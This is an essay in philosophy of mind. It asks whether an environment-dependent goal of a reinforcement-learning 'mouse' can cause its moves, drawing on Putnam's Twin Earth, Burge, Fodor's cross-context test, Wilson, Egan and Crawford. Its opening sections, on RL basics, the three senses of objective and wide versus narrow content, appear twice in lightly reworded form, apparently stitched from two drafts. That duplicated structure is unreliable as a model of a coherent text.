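# Can a trained agent's goal cause its behaviour if the goal depends on the environment?

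## What it means to say that a trained agent has a goal

A trained agent is a system that learned how to choose its actions through training rather than following hand-written rules. Developers and researchers usually describe such agents by their goals, such as getting a coin or a high score. These descriptions often predict well what the agent will do next, but it is less clear what makes them true, or whether the goal helps cause the agent's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a small case in which both difficulties appear. A mouse in a grid learns to search for cheese, but it only detects something yellow. They hold that the mouse can still be directed towards cheese, because the environment partly defines an agent's goal.

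Suppose they are right. The mouse turns left because there is yellow on the left, and cheese affects its turning only through yellow. The facts about the environment that make a search for yellow a search for cheese would then seem to play no part in causing the movements. Philosophers have made roughly this argument against all causes that depend on the environment. A goal of this sort might correctly describe the mouse without being one of the causes of its turning.

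Rajcic and Søgaard support their claim briefly, with examples. Besides the mouse, they mention a therapist who explains to a client that she is really searching for recognition, and an astronomer who explains to an astronaut that she is on her way to Venus and not, as she thinks, to the Evening Star. These cases are less alike than they look. The client may have a desire that she has not noticed, and that desire could be entirely inside her. The astronaut has one destination with two names. Only in the mouse example does nothing inside the agent distinguish the supposed goal, cheese, from other yellow things, so a sceptic can reply that the mouse is after yellow and that "cheese" is our interpretation. To judge between these two readings, we need to know more about how such a mouse comes to be.

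### How reinforcement learning makes a mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard do not specify how their mouse learned. I will assume it is a simulated mouse that learned by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas treats the environment as everything that the agent interacts with but cannot change at will. By this criterion, even parts of an agent's own body can belong to its environment.

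At each step the mouse receives an observation, such as the colours of the twenty-five squares around it, and then moves one square. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the two standard models of an environment. In a Markov decision process the agent observes the full state directly, and in the partially observable version it receives only an observation. The mouse's maze is partially observable, because whether a yellow square holds cheese or painted wood is part of the state but not of the observation. The mouse's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In a very simple agent the policy is a table with a row for each observation. In most current agents it is a neural network, and the numbers that determine the network's output are its weights.

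Outside the policy stands the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. Ours returns 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 at every other step. The stream of numbers that results (0, 0, 0, 1) is the reward signal, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights, so that moves which tended to precede reward become more likely. What the algorithm tries to increase is an expected sum,

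r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, and a policy that walks straight to the cheese, the square next to the cheese has an expected value of 1, a square two steps away has 0.9, and a square three steps away 0.81. So a square can have a high expected value although the mouse never receives any reward there. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee: grinding the beans is not rewarding, but it has value as a step on the way to the cup.

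Engineers usually stop training an agent at some point, fix its weights and put it to use. Abel and colleagues call this habit "learning as finding a solution". They consider it one of the field's unexamined assumptions and want more study of agents that keep adapting. The difference between the two kinds of agent matters here because, once our mouse's weights are fixed, the reward function plays no further part in running it. If reward was never among the mouse's observations, an engineer could delete the function from the program and the mouse would take exactly the same steps as before.

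### Three things called the objective

This mouse's "objective" can mean the reward function, the outcome that the mouse's behaviour reliably brings about, or the content of an inner state that guides the behaviour (what the state is about, or what would satisfy it). In the maze where the mouse trained, everything yellow is cheese and all the cheese is yellow, so there is no reason to distinguish these three meanings there. But a few changes to the maze are enough to make them differ.

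If we fix the mouse's weights and then rewrite the reward function so that it returns 1 for staying away from cheese, the objective, in the sense of the reward function, is reversed. The mouse still walks to the cheese, and nothing inside it has changed.

Suppose we restore the old reward function and replace the yellow cheese with a white mozzarella and a yellow sponge. The mouse goes to the sponge, and the reward function returns 0. In this maze, the mouse's behaviour reliably brings it into contact with sponges. The sceptic and Rajcic and Søgaard would dispute whether the state guiding the mouse has a different content from before. The mouse has succeeded if it was after yellow, but if it was after cheese it has made a mistake, which is natural given how it learned.

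If we put a pane of glass in front of the yellow cheese, the mouse pushes against the glass and never reaches the cheese. Its behaviour no longer brings about arrival, though the inner state that drives the pushing is presumably the same one that used to drive the walking. Conversely, a mouse that only keeps the wall on its left will reach the cheese in every maze where that wall leads there, even though it has no inner state that we could plausibly call a state about cheese.

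Reliable outcomes have a further weakness as evidence of a goal, which Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity. A mouse that reliably reaches the cheese may be aiming at this piece or at any piece, at eating it now or at having it for later, or only at the protein. In general, if adding a proposition to the description of a goal makes the goal narrower, behaviour in a given set of mazes may fit both goals equally well. In the training maze, "the cheese", "the yellow thing" and "the square where the reward function returns 1" all pick out the same square. More varied mazes would exclude some of the candidates, but no finite set of mazes excludes all of them.

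A goal can be a target state, a condition of the world that an agent's actions lead towards, such as being where the cheese is. It can also be a measure of success, a quantity that ranks states as better or worse. In reinforcement learning, the word officially has the second meaning. The field's reward hypothesis, which Haas quotes from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Abel and colleagues doubt that this covers every goal. They cite a proof by Michael Bowling and others that a reward function of the usual kind can express a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, one of which requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes. Someone who cannot compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast has preferences that no such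 function can express.

More importantly for the mouse, the hypothesis locates the goal outside it. Haas observes that in machine learning the researcher designs the reward to communicate what she wants the agent to achieve. A goal in this sense depends on the environment by definition, and we learn more from it about the researcher than about the mouse. It could still have influenced the mouse by affecting the weights during training, but once the weights stop changing, it is nowhere in the mouse. A more complicated agent may contain its own measure of success, such as a learned estimate of the value of each square. We can then ask what this is an estimate of, as we can ask what any inner state represents.

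So the objective whose causal role is unclear is the content of the state that guides the behaviour. Philosophers have studied content mainly in people, and have found that it also seems to depend on things outside the person who has it.

### Content, wide and narrow

People always believe or desire something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* calls this something the content of the belief or desire. It once seemed obvious that whatever determines content is inside the thinker. Hilary Putnam (1973) argued that the traditional picture of meaning combines two assumptions that nothing can satisfy together. The first is that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that meaning determines which things the term applies to. He supported the argument with a story, which he told again in his better-known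 1975 paper *The meaning of 'meaning'*.

In Putnam's thought experiment, a planet called Twin Earth is almost identical to ours and has a molecule-for-molecule copy of you. The only difference is that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but another compound that looks, tastes and behaves like water. The year is 1750, so no chemist on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. You say "Water is wet", and your twin makes the same sounds. Your sentence is about water and is true only if water is wet, but your twin's is about the other liquid, which philosophers call "twater", so its truth doesn't depend on whether water is wet. Putnam concluded that the meanings of words depend partly on the speaker's environment. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended this conclusion to beliefs and desires, because we identify these by their contents. If the contents differ, you and your twin have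 different beliefs, even though nothing inside your heads is different.

Burge's 1979 thought experiment varies the community and keeps the chemistry the same. A man has many beliefs about arthritis, most of them true, but he also believes falsely that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction when a doctor tells him so. Burge then imagines the man with the same body, dispositions and experiences in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. His belief is true there, and Burge argues that it is also a different belief, because the word does not mean arthritis in that community.

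Wide content depends on an agent's surroundings or history, while narrow content depends only on what is inside the agent. A state with wide content is still inside the agent. Donald Davidson compared such states to sunburn, which is on the skin even though it counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Similarly, if the mouse has a cheese-directed state, that state is in the mouse, though what makes it cheese-directed may be elsewhere.

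Some philosophers dispute what these stories show. Tim Crane replied to Burge that the patient's dispositions are the same in both communities, so there is no reason to credit him with two different concepts. Others distrust the use of intuitions about imaginary cases. I also think Burge's argument applies only to someone who uses a public word and defers to experts about it. Our mouse does not do this, though an agent trained on human text might. Putnam's argument requires only an inner state that connects with one kind of thing in the surroundings, and a second kind that the system cannot tell from the first.

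## What it means to say that a trained agent has a goal

A trained agent is a system that acquired its way of choosing actions through training rather than from hand-written rules. The people who build and study such agents usually describe them by their goals, such as getting a coin or a high score. These descriptions often predict well what the agent will do next, but it is less clear what makes them true, or whether the goal helps cause the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a small case that raises both questions. A mouse in a grid learns to search for cheese, although it registers only something yellow. They hold that the mouse can still be directed towards cheese, because the environment partly defines an agent's goal, and so the goal need not lie wholly inside the agent.

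Suppose an agent's goal depends partly on its environment. The mouse turns left because there is yellow on the left, and cheese affects its turning only by way of yellow. If the environment is what makes the mouse's search for yellow a search for cheese, that contribution would seem to have no effect on how the mouse moves. Philosophers have made roughly this argument against all causes that depend on the environment in this way. "Seeking cheese" might correctly describe the mouse's goal without that goal helping to cause the turn.

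Rajcic and Søgaard support their claim only briefly, with examples. Besides the mouse, they describe a therapist who explains to a client that she is really searching for recognition, and an astronomer who explains to an astronaut that she is on her way to Venus and not, as she thinks, to the Evening Star. These cases differ. The client may simply have a desire that she hasn't noticed, which could be entirely inside her. The astronaut has one destination under two names. Only the mouse has nothing in it that distinguishes its supposed goal from other things of the same colour, so a sceptic can reply that the mouse is after yellow and that "cheese" is our interpretation. To judge between these two readings, we need to know more about how such a mouse comes to be.

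### How reinforcement learning makes a mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard do not specify how their mouse learned. We will assume it is a simulated mouse trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas takes the environment to be everything outside the agent that it interacts with but cannot change at will. Even parts of an agent's own body often belong to its environment.

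At each step the mouse receives an observation, such as the colours of the twenty-five squares around it, which is less than the full state of the maze. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes two standard models of an environment. In a Markov decision process the agent observes the state directly, and in the partially observable version it receives only an observation. The mouse's maze is partially observable, because the mouse's observation doesn't include whether a yellow square holds cheese or painted wood, which is part of the state. The mouse then acts by moving one square. The rule that takes it from observations to actions is its policy. In a very simple agent the policy is a table with a row for each observation. In many others it is a neural network, and the numbers that determine the network's output are its weights.

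Outside the policy stands the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. Ours returns 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 at every other step. The stream of numbers that results (0, 0, 0, 1) is the reward signal, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights, so that moves which tended to precede reward become more likely. What the algorithm tries to increase is the expected value of a sum,

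r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, and a policy that walks straight to the cheese, the square next to the cheese has an expected value of 1, a square two steps away has 0.9, and a square three steps away 0.81. So a square can have a high expected value although the mouse never receives any reward there. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee: grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has value as a step on the way to the cup.

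Engineers usually stop training an agent at some point, fix its weights and put it to use. Abel and colleagues call this habit "learning as finding a solution". They consider it one of the field's implicit dogmas and would like to see more study of agents that keep adapting. It matters a good deal here whether the agent is still learning. Once our mouse's weights are fixed, the reward function no longer affects its behaviour, as long as reward was never among its observations. An engineer could delete the function from the program and the mouse would take exactly the same steps as before.

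### Three things called the objective

This mouse's "goal" can mean the reward function, the outcome that the mouse's behaviour reliably brings about, or the content of an inner state that guides the mouse (what the state is about, or what would satisfy it). In the maze where the mouse trained, all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, so there is no reason to distinguish the three meanings there. A few changes to the maze are enough to make the three goals differ.

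If we fix the mouse's weights and then rewrite the reward function to return 1 for staying away from cheese, we reverse the objective in the sense of the reward function. Nothing inside the mouse changes, and it still walks to the cheese.

Now suppose we restore the old reward function and replace the yellow cheese with a white mozzarella and a yellow sponge. The mouse goes to the sponge, and the reward function returns 0. In this maze, the behaviour reliably brings about contact with sponges. The sceptic and Rajcic and Søgaard would dispute what the guiding state is about. The mouse has succeeded if it was after yellow, but if it was after cheese, it has made a mistake that is natural given how it learned.

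If we instead leave the yellow cheese where it was and put a pane of glass in front of it, the mouse pushes against the glass and never reaches the cheese. The outcome has changed, but the inner state that drives the pushing is presumably the same one that used to drive the walking. The original outcome can also occur without such a state. A mouse whose whole policy is to keep the wall on its left will reach the cheese in every maze where that wall leads there, yet it has no inner state that is plausibly about cheese.

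Reliable outcomes have a further weakness, which Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity: they may fit both a broad goal and a narrower one. A mouse that reliably reaches the cheese may be aiming at this piece or at any piece, at eating it now or at having it for later, or only at the protein in it. In general, if adding a proposition to the description of a goal makes the goal narrower, the behaviour recorded in a given set of mazes may fit both goals equally well. In the training maze, "the cheese", "the yellow thing" and "the square where the reward function returns 1" all refer to the same square. More varied mazes would rule out some of the candidate goals and leave others.

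The word "goal" is also ambiguous between a target state and a measure of success. A target state is a condition of the world that an agent's actions lead towards, such as being where the cheese is. A measure of success is a quantity by which states count as better or worse. Reinforcement learning officially uses the second sense. Its reward hypothesis, which Haas quotes from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, is that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Abel and colleagues doubt that this covers every goal. They cite a proof by Michael Bowling and others that, on a natural reading of the hypothesis, a reward function can express a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms, one of which requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes. A reward function therefore cannot express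 the preferences of a person who finds a walk on the beach and a breakfast impossible to compare.

For the mouse, it matters more that the hypothesis locates the goal outside the agent, in the reward. In machine learning, as Haas observes, the researcher designs the reward to communicate what she wants the agent to achieve. A goal in this sense depends on the environment by definition. It may have influenced the mouse by affecting its weights during training, but it is not a state of the mouse. A more complicated agent may contain its own measure of success, such as a learned estimate of the value of each square. We can then ask what the estimate represents, as we can for any inner state.

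So the objective with the unclear causal role is the content of the state that guides the agent's behaviour. Philosophers have studied content mainly in people, and many have concluded that the content of people's mental states also depends partly on things outside them.

### Content, wide and narrow

The content of a belief or desire is what is believed or desired, in the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*. What fixes this content may lie partly outside the thinker. Hilary Putnam (1973) argued that the traditional picture of meaning combines two assumptions that nothing can satisfy together. The first is that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that meaning determines which things the term applies to. He attacked these assumptions with a thought experiment, which he repeated in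 a longer paper, *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975).

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound other than H₂O that looks, tastes and feels like water. It has a copy of you, alike down to the molecules. The year is 1750, so no chemist on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. You and your twin both say "Water is wet". Your sentence is about water and is true only if water is wet, while your twin's is about the other liquid, which philosophers call "twater", and is true only if twater is wet. Putnam concluded that two people's words can differ in meaning even if nothing inside their heads differs. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended this conclusion to beliefs and desires. We identify these by their contents, so if the contents differ, you and your twin have different beliefs.

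Burge's 1979 case varies the community instead of the chemistry. A man has many beliefs about arthritis, including the false belief that he has it in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, and he would accept the correction if a doctor told him so. If he had the same dispositions and experiences in a community where doctors used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh, his belief would be true. Burge argues that it would also be a different belief, because the word would not mean arthritis in that community.

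Wide content depends in this way on an agent's surroundings or history, while narrow content depends only on what is inside the agent. A state with wide content is still inside the agent. Donald Davidson compared this to sunburn, which is on the skin even though it must be caused by the sun to count as sunburn. If the mouse has a cheese-directed state, that state is in the mouse, though what makes it cheese-directed may be outside.

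Neither story persuades everyone. Tim Crane replied to Burge that the patient has the same dispositions in both communities, so there is no reason to credit him with two different concepts. Others distrust any argument that relies on intuitions about imaginary cases. Burge's argument also requires someone who uses a public word and defers to experts about it. Our mouse does not do this, though an agent trained on human text arguably might. Putnam's argument requires only an inner state that connects with one kind of thing in the surroundings, and a second kind that the system cannot tell from the first.

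The sceptic's proposal that the mouse is really after yellow still does not give the mouse's inner state narrow content. Suppose the network receives three numbers for each square, for red, green and blue. Yellow is then the pattern in which the first two are high and the third is low. If the same network is connected to a camera that delivers the numbers in reverse order, cyan produces this pattern, because its blue and green are high and its red is low. The mouse will then walk to cyan squares, so its inner state is about yellow only given a certain kind of camera. A similar problem arises for people. Some philosophers hoped that you and your twin at least share a belief about "the colourless, drinkable liquid". Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Burge's claim that his argument applies to all concepts known by observation, including "colourless".

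In 1987, Jerry Fodor proposed instead that narrow content is a function that takes a context and returns a wide content. In the mouse, it would be whatever yields "cheese" in one maze and "sponge" in another. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a function has no truth conditions by itself, so it is not content in any recognisable sense. The objection seems strong for goals, since nothing would count as attaining the function.

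### The same weights in two mazes

Twin Earth is fictional and slightly flawed, because people are largely water and a twin without any H₂O could not match them molecule for molecule. With a learned agent, an engineer can actually run the experiment by copying the file that holds the mouse's weights and running the copy in a second maze, where the yellow lumps are wax. The two policies have identical weights. As long as wax and cheese look alike to the mouse, both mice also receive the same observations and make the same moves, but one reaches cheese and the other reaches wax. They are intrinsic duplicates, meaning that they are exactly alike inside, whatever their surroundings and pasts.

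The copy could be said to be after wax, or to be after cheese but in the wrong maze, since its weights come from training on cheese. Copying changes the surroundings but not where the weights came from. To vary the past as well, we can train two mice from the beginning, one among lumps of cheese and the other among lumps of wax. The first mouse's reward function returns 1 for reaching cheese, and the second's returns 1 for reaching wax. If the mice have the same initial weights, random choices and arithmetic, the two training algorithms process identical numbers at every step and must end with identical weights. The mice then differ in surroundings, reward function and history, but are the same inside. If a goal can be wide, meaning that it depends partly on things outside the agent, these two mice may have different goals. Any goal they share purely because they are the same inside cannot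 be a goal of getting cheese.

### Causes and the properties of causes

A state with wide content can still be a cause, since it is in the mouse and can set off a movement like any other state. The doubt is whether its content makes any difference to what it causes. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a 1988 example from Fred Dretske, who wrote at length on how meaning could matter to behaviour. A soprano's high notes may shatter glass, but what they mean is irrelevant to that effect. Her singing causes the shattering, and it has both a pitch and a meaning, because she is singing words. But the glass breaks because of the pitch, and it would also have broken if she had sung the same note on a nonsense syllable.

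The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) distinguishes whether an event is a cause from which of its properties are causally relevant. A property is causally relevant if the event has its effect in virtue of having that property. Some accounts also distinguish causal relevance from causal efficacy, and call a property efficacious only if it produces the effect itself. On these accounts, a property could be relevant to an effect that another property produces.

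We take for granted that the content of people's beliefs is relevant to what they do. A summary of the problem on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, gives the example of someone who puts a bucket over a fire because they believe the water in it is frozen. The content matters because they would not have done this if they had believed the water was steaming hot. Yet part of what makes this a belief about water is outside the person, as in Putnam's example.

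Suppose the mouse turns left at a fork, and let s be the state of its policy that caused the turn. Let G be the property of being directed at cheese, and assume that s has G partly because of the mouse's surroundings, its reward function or its history. Did s cause the turn at least partly in virtue of having G? If not, "it turned left because it was after cheese" may still be a convenient thing to say, but being after cheese would be as irrelevant to the turn as the meaning of a soprano's words is to her voice shattering a glass.

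One possible answer is that G does not cause the behaviour, which leaves open what does. Stephen Stich concluded that content plays no role in an explanatory psychology of people, and a similar view of the mouse would leave only patterns of numbers as causes. Someone who believes in narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the agent, would still count a goal among the causes, but that goal would not be specifically about cheese.

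People who answer yes give different reasons. Some point out that G and the inner pattern reliably occur together in the mouse's usual maze, so it may be true that the mouse would not have turned left if it had not been after cheese. They think the truth of such conditionals is enough for causal relevance. Dretske held that what an inner state indicated while the agent was learning explains why that state came to control the movement. Others change the effect to be explained from turning left to going for the cheese. A left turn may require only yellow, but going for the cheese is partly defined by cheese, so a cause that involves cheese might suit it.

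Some philosophers also reject the contrast between causing and explaining on which the question relies. They count a property as causally relevant if it figures in our best causal explanations, and "after cheese" might well figure in them. The essay *Dretske and the causality of reasons* keeps the contrast and argues that a reason can explain an action without causing it. In its example, a man setting off to visit a friend posts a letter on the way because his wife asks him to as he leaves. His visit helps to explain why he posted the letter, although only her request and his wish to oblige her moved him to post it. The example is not very good, because she would not have asked him if he had not been leaving, which makes his leaving look like an ordinary cause.

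Rajcic and Søgaard go further and doubt that there are objective facts about goals. They argue that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits the system, and they suggest giving up the assumption that goals inside an agent cause its behaviour. This is in tension with their mouse example. If there is no fact about what an agent's goal is, there is no fact about whether the mouse's goal is cheese or just something yellow, so the example can't show that a goal lies partly outside the agent.

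Several of the positive answers are compatible with denying that the goal causes the movement itself. For example, someone may hold that cheese helps explain why training left the mouse with a policy that takes such steps, even though it is irrelevant to the step the mouse takes now.

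## The argument that only inner states can move a body

A short argument suggests that a goal that depends on the environment cannot be among the causes of a movement:

1. An agent's inner states produce its movements. Its surroundings affect how it moves only by affecting those states.
2. So intrinsic duplicates in the same circumstances move alike.
3. The states of intrinsic duplicates can differ in wide content.
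4. So a difference in wide content, by itself, makes no difference to how an agent moves.

Most people who accept this argument also conclude that a state never causes a movement in virtue of its wide content.

### Two mice at a fork

In the earlier example, two mice have the same weights, but one is in the cheese maze and the other is in the wax maze. When each comes to a fork with a lump on the left, both receive the same seventy-five numbers, three colour values for each square in view. If the network gives going left a score of 3.1, going ahead 0.4 and going right −1.2, and the mouse makes the move with the highest score, both mice go left. An engineer could follow the arithmetic from beginning to end without learning which maze the mouse was in.

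If training determines wide content, both copies have cheese as their goal, so the argument has to use the pair of mice that trained separately, one among cheese and the other among wax. Both of those mice would also go left.

"The same circumstances" has to mean that the same things reach the mouse, since one maze contains cheese and the other doesn't. If cheese disappears when a mouse arrives and wax stays where it is, the two mice will start to receive different numbers and may go different ways. This is consistent with the argument, because the difference between wax and cheese has then entered the mice through their cameras. The same goes for mice that are still learning. If the reward function returns 1 only for cheese, the mouse in the wax maze gets only zeros, and the training algorithm will eventually change how it moves, by which time the two mice are no longer duplicates.

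### Stich, Fodor and Kim

In 1978 Stephen Stich imagined being secretly replaced by an exact physical replica. The replica behaves just as he would have done, but many of its beliefs would differ from his in wide content because it has never met his friends or seen his house. Stich argued that since psychology tries to explain behaviour, it can ignore whatever distinguishes him from his replica. This replacement argument supports what he called the principle of autonomy, which Wilson (1992) quotes in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*. According to this principle, psychologists should study only states that supervene on the organism's current, internal, physical state, meaning that they cannot differ unless that physical state differs. History and surroundings would then matter to psychology only through their effects on that physical state.

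In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor based his version of the argument on causal powers, meaning what a thing can bring about. He claimed that sciences sort things by their causal powers, and that these powers are fixed by a thing's own microstructure, which for a mental state is the structure of the brain. He concluded that twins with the same brains have mental states with the same powers, and that a scientific psychology should treat these states as the same. Otherwise, he thought, the water on Earth and the different liquid on Twin Earth would have to affect the twins' minds without affecting their bodies, and no mechanism could do that.

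Jaegwon Kim argued in 1982 that many ordinary psychological states combine something inner with something outer. Knowing that a bridge is safe, for example, requires that the bridge actually be safe, but you will step onto it just as readily if you merely believe it is. Kim held that psychology needs only inner states like this belief for its explanations. He is better known for the wider worry that physical causes leave nothing for any mental property to cause. This worry rests partly on the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the completeness of the physical. It would threaten a goal entirely inside the mouse just as much as one that depended on cheese.

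Stich, Fodor and Kim all deny that the difference between cheese and wax helps to explain our mouse's left turn, but they would explain the turn in different ways. Stich would appeal to the pattern of numbers in the network. Fodor wanted to keep beliefs and desires as causes, so he would look for a content that the two mice share. On Kim's view, wanting cheese and wanting wax may have a state in common, and this state would explain the turn.

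### Swapping the contexts

An obvious reply to Fodor is that, in their own mazes, one mouse's state leads to contact with cheese and the other's to contact with wax, which looks like a difference in causal powers. Fodor answered with the cross-context test, which says that two things have the same causal powers if and only if they would have the same effects in the same context, for every context that the laws of nature allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of an astronaut who easily lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon. If you can't do this on Earth, it doesn't follow that the astronaut is stronger, because we would have to compare you in the same place. Similarly, if we swap the mice, the one from the cheese maze will walk to the wax and the other will walk to the cheese, so their states have the same powers by Fodor's test.

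Fodor supported the test with an example in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle whenever a certain dime of his lies heads up, and a T-particle whenever it lies tails up. He can change every particle from one kind to the other by turning the dime over. He said it would be mad for physics to use this distinction, because being an H-particle makes no difference to what a particle can cause. A physicist could insist that H-particles have a special power, since only they cause "H-particle interactions", but this would just apply the same useless label to the effects. Fodor thought that people who distinguish the twins' mental states by their wide contents make the same mistake.

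Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, accepts that the label is useless, but on the grounds that it explains nothing that ordinary physics leaves unexplained. She sees nothing wrong in principle with sorting particles by their relation to something else, such as a coin. If she is right, we have to find out whether wide content explains anything before we can reject it, because being relational is not enough to rule it out.

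Wide content does seem to explain something about the mouse. If we know which mouse trained on cheese, we know which one has made a mistake when it arrives at a lump of wax, and we can predict that it will go unrewarded there if training resumes. We learn nothing comparable about a particle from the position of Fodor's dime. But the label "after cheese" doesn't help us predict the turn at the fork if we already have the weights and the seventy-five numbers. Wide content is therefore more useful than the H-particle label, but this doesn't yet make it relevant to the movement.

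Egan also doubts that we can infer a thing's causal powers from the kinds of effect it has. She describes two answering machines that are physically identical and produce the same sounds. One, made for single people, says "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and says "Isle of View. Please leave a message." A linguist would count these as different messages, but the difference comes from where each machine is used, and the machines have the same causal powers. So it would be a mistake to infer that the machines differ inside because the messages differ, or that the messages are the same because the machines are. Egan thinks that Fodor and his opponents both made inferences of this sort about the twins. Even if "looking for cheese" and "looking for wax" are different kinds of behaviour, it does not follow that different powers in the two mice produce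 them.

### Sciences that sort things by their relations

Tyler Burge, whose arthritis patient appeared earlier, accepts the premise that surroundings act on us only through our bodies. He wrote in 1986 that "causation is local", but that how we individuate a state, or decide which state it is, may depend on facts about the surroundings. He and others have pointed out that established sciences routinely classify things this way. Egan mentions geologists, who separate igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed, and biologists, who would not count a new animal as a pterodactyl if it matched the extinct ones in every respect except ancestry. No one takes the geologists' classification to mean that a rock's origin acts on it from a distance.

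This reply answers Fodor's worry about a mysterious mechanism. As Egan observes, causes are particular states and events, and a mental state can cause a movement as long as some brain state realises it. Everyone in this dispute can accept that. They can still disagree about whether the mouse's state causes the turn because it is directed at cheese, and the way geologists classify rocks by their origins does not settle that question.

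Wilson objects to Fodor's argument by distinguishing two senses of "causal powers". In the restricted sense, a thing's powers depend only on what it is like inside. Fodor is then right that duplicates share all their powers, but wrong that sciences sort everything by powers. Wilson's counterexamples include viral diseases, which are grouped together because viruses cause them, though they affect patients very differently. Similarly, a person is a criminal because of laws, and a species consists of organisms that share a history and are reproductively isolated from others. In the extended sense, a thing's powers also depend on its relations and history. Sciences may then sort everything by powers, but duplicates need not share them. Fodor's argument needs both claims to be true in the same sense, and Wilson finds no such sense.

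One could answer that historical categories are only a first step towards inner ones. Wilson considers this answer, using the victims of the Hiroshima bombing as an example. Their presence at the bombing explains why many of them later developed cancer. But damage to their cells or genes now produces the cancer, and those who escaped the damage did not develop that cancer. A doctor who could detect the damage directly would no longer need to ask where the patient had been. Similarly, physics replaced weight with mass, which is in the body itself, together with gravitational force. Wilson replies that many relational categories are hard to replace in this way. For example, removing the star from the idea of a planet does not improve the idea.

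I think Wilson is right about the sciences, but not all of his examples support the claim that the mouse's cheese-directed goal causes its behaviour. The Hiroshima case closely resembles the mouse's and favours the sceptic. The mouse's history with cheese explains its weights, and those weights, together with its present observation, determine which way it turns. Planets are less like the mouse because a star pulls on its planet all the time, so a duplicate rock with no star nearby is in different circumstances and will travel differently. The argument allows a relation to matter when it carries an influence of this kind, but the difference between cheese and wax in the two mazes carries no influence to the mouse. Wilson distinguishes whether relational kinds can be causes from whether the relations that define them are causally responsible for anything. He thinks that if relational kinds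 can be causes, it is hard to deny that these relations are causally responsible for something, but in the mouse's case denying it still seems quite natural.

Burge offered a further example against the cross-context test, involving a heart and a physically identical organ whose function is to pump waste. A surgeon could exchange them, and each would then do the other's job, so by Fodor's test they have the same causal powers. But biologists would count them as different kinds of organ, because they identify what an organ does relative to its normal environment. If the normal environment of our mouse is the maze where it trained, we could similarly say that its state has the power to bring it to cheese. This is a reasonable way to talk about what the state is for, but it doesn't change what causes the mouse's next step. The next contraction of either organ likewise depends on the muscle and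 the signals it receives, whatever liquid the organ normally pumps.

### Which relations can affect a movement

Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, thinks that both Fodor and Burge argued at too general a level, and proposes to look at relations one at a time. Fodor gave reasons to think that the particular relations in Putnam's and Burge's stories do not affect causal powers, but concluded that no relations do in psychology. Burge found many relations that matter in other sciences, but did not show directly that the ones in those stories matter.

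He begins with a planet, Terra, that orbits a star called Sol. If we replaced Sol with an exact twin, Terra would follow the same ellipse, so being a planet of Sol rather than of Twin Sol makes no difference to the shape of its path. If there were no star at all, Terra would move quite differently. Being a planet therefore affects what Terra does, although it is a relation to something outside Terra. Crawford then tells a parallel story about Roxanne, a devotee of Elvis Presley, who asks Elvis for his autograph. She would also have asked a twin or a good impersonator, and she would not have asked Elvis if he had been in disguise. What matters is that she sees someone who looks like Elvis. Her behaviour falls under a rough psychological law:

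if x looks like Elvis and Roxanne sees x, then Roxanne asks x for an autograph.

The law involves something outside Roxanne, but only through a feature she can detect. In general, Crawford thinks "bearing a relation to something that is F" can affect an agent's causal powers if F is a feature to which the agent is sensitive, while "bearing a relation to this very individual" or "to this very chemical kind" cannot. He treats water the same way. People drink what looks and tastes like water, so they would also drink the liquid on Twin Earth.

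For the mouse, the corresponding law is that if there is a yellow lump on the left and nothing yellow elsewhere, the mouse goes left. Without the lump, it would presumably not have turned. An engineer could have made it turn anyway by feeding the network false numbers, but that is not what would have happened if the square had been empty. Since the lump is in the maze, the environment is causally relevant to the turn. This part of Crawford's account seems convincing, and it shows that an argument from local causes need not rule out everything except inner states. But it gives little help to Rajcic and Søgaard, who hold that the mouse is directed at cheese, because among the outside properties they could use to define its goal, the one that helps produce the turn is being yellow.

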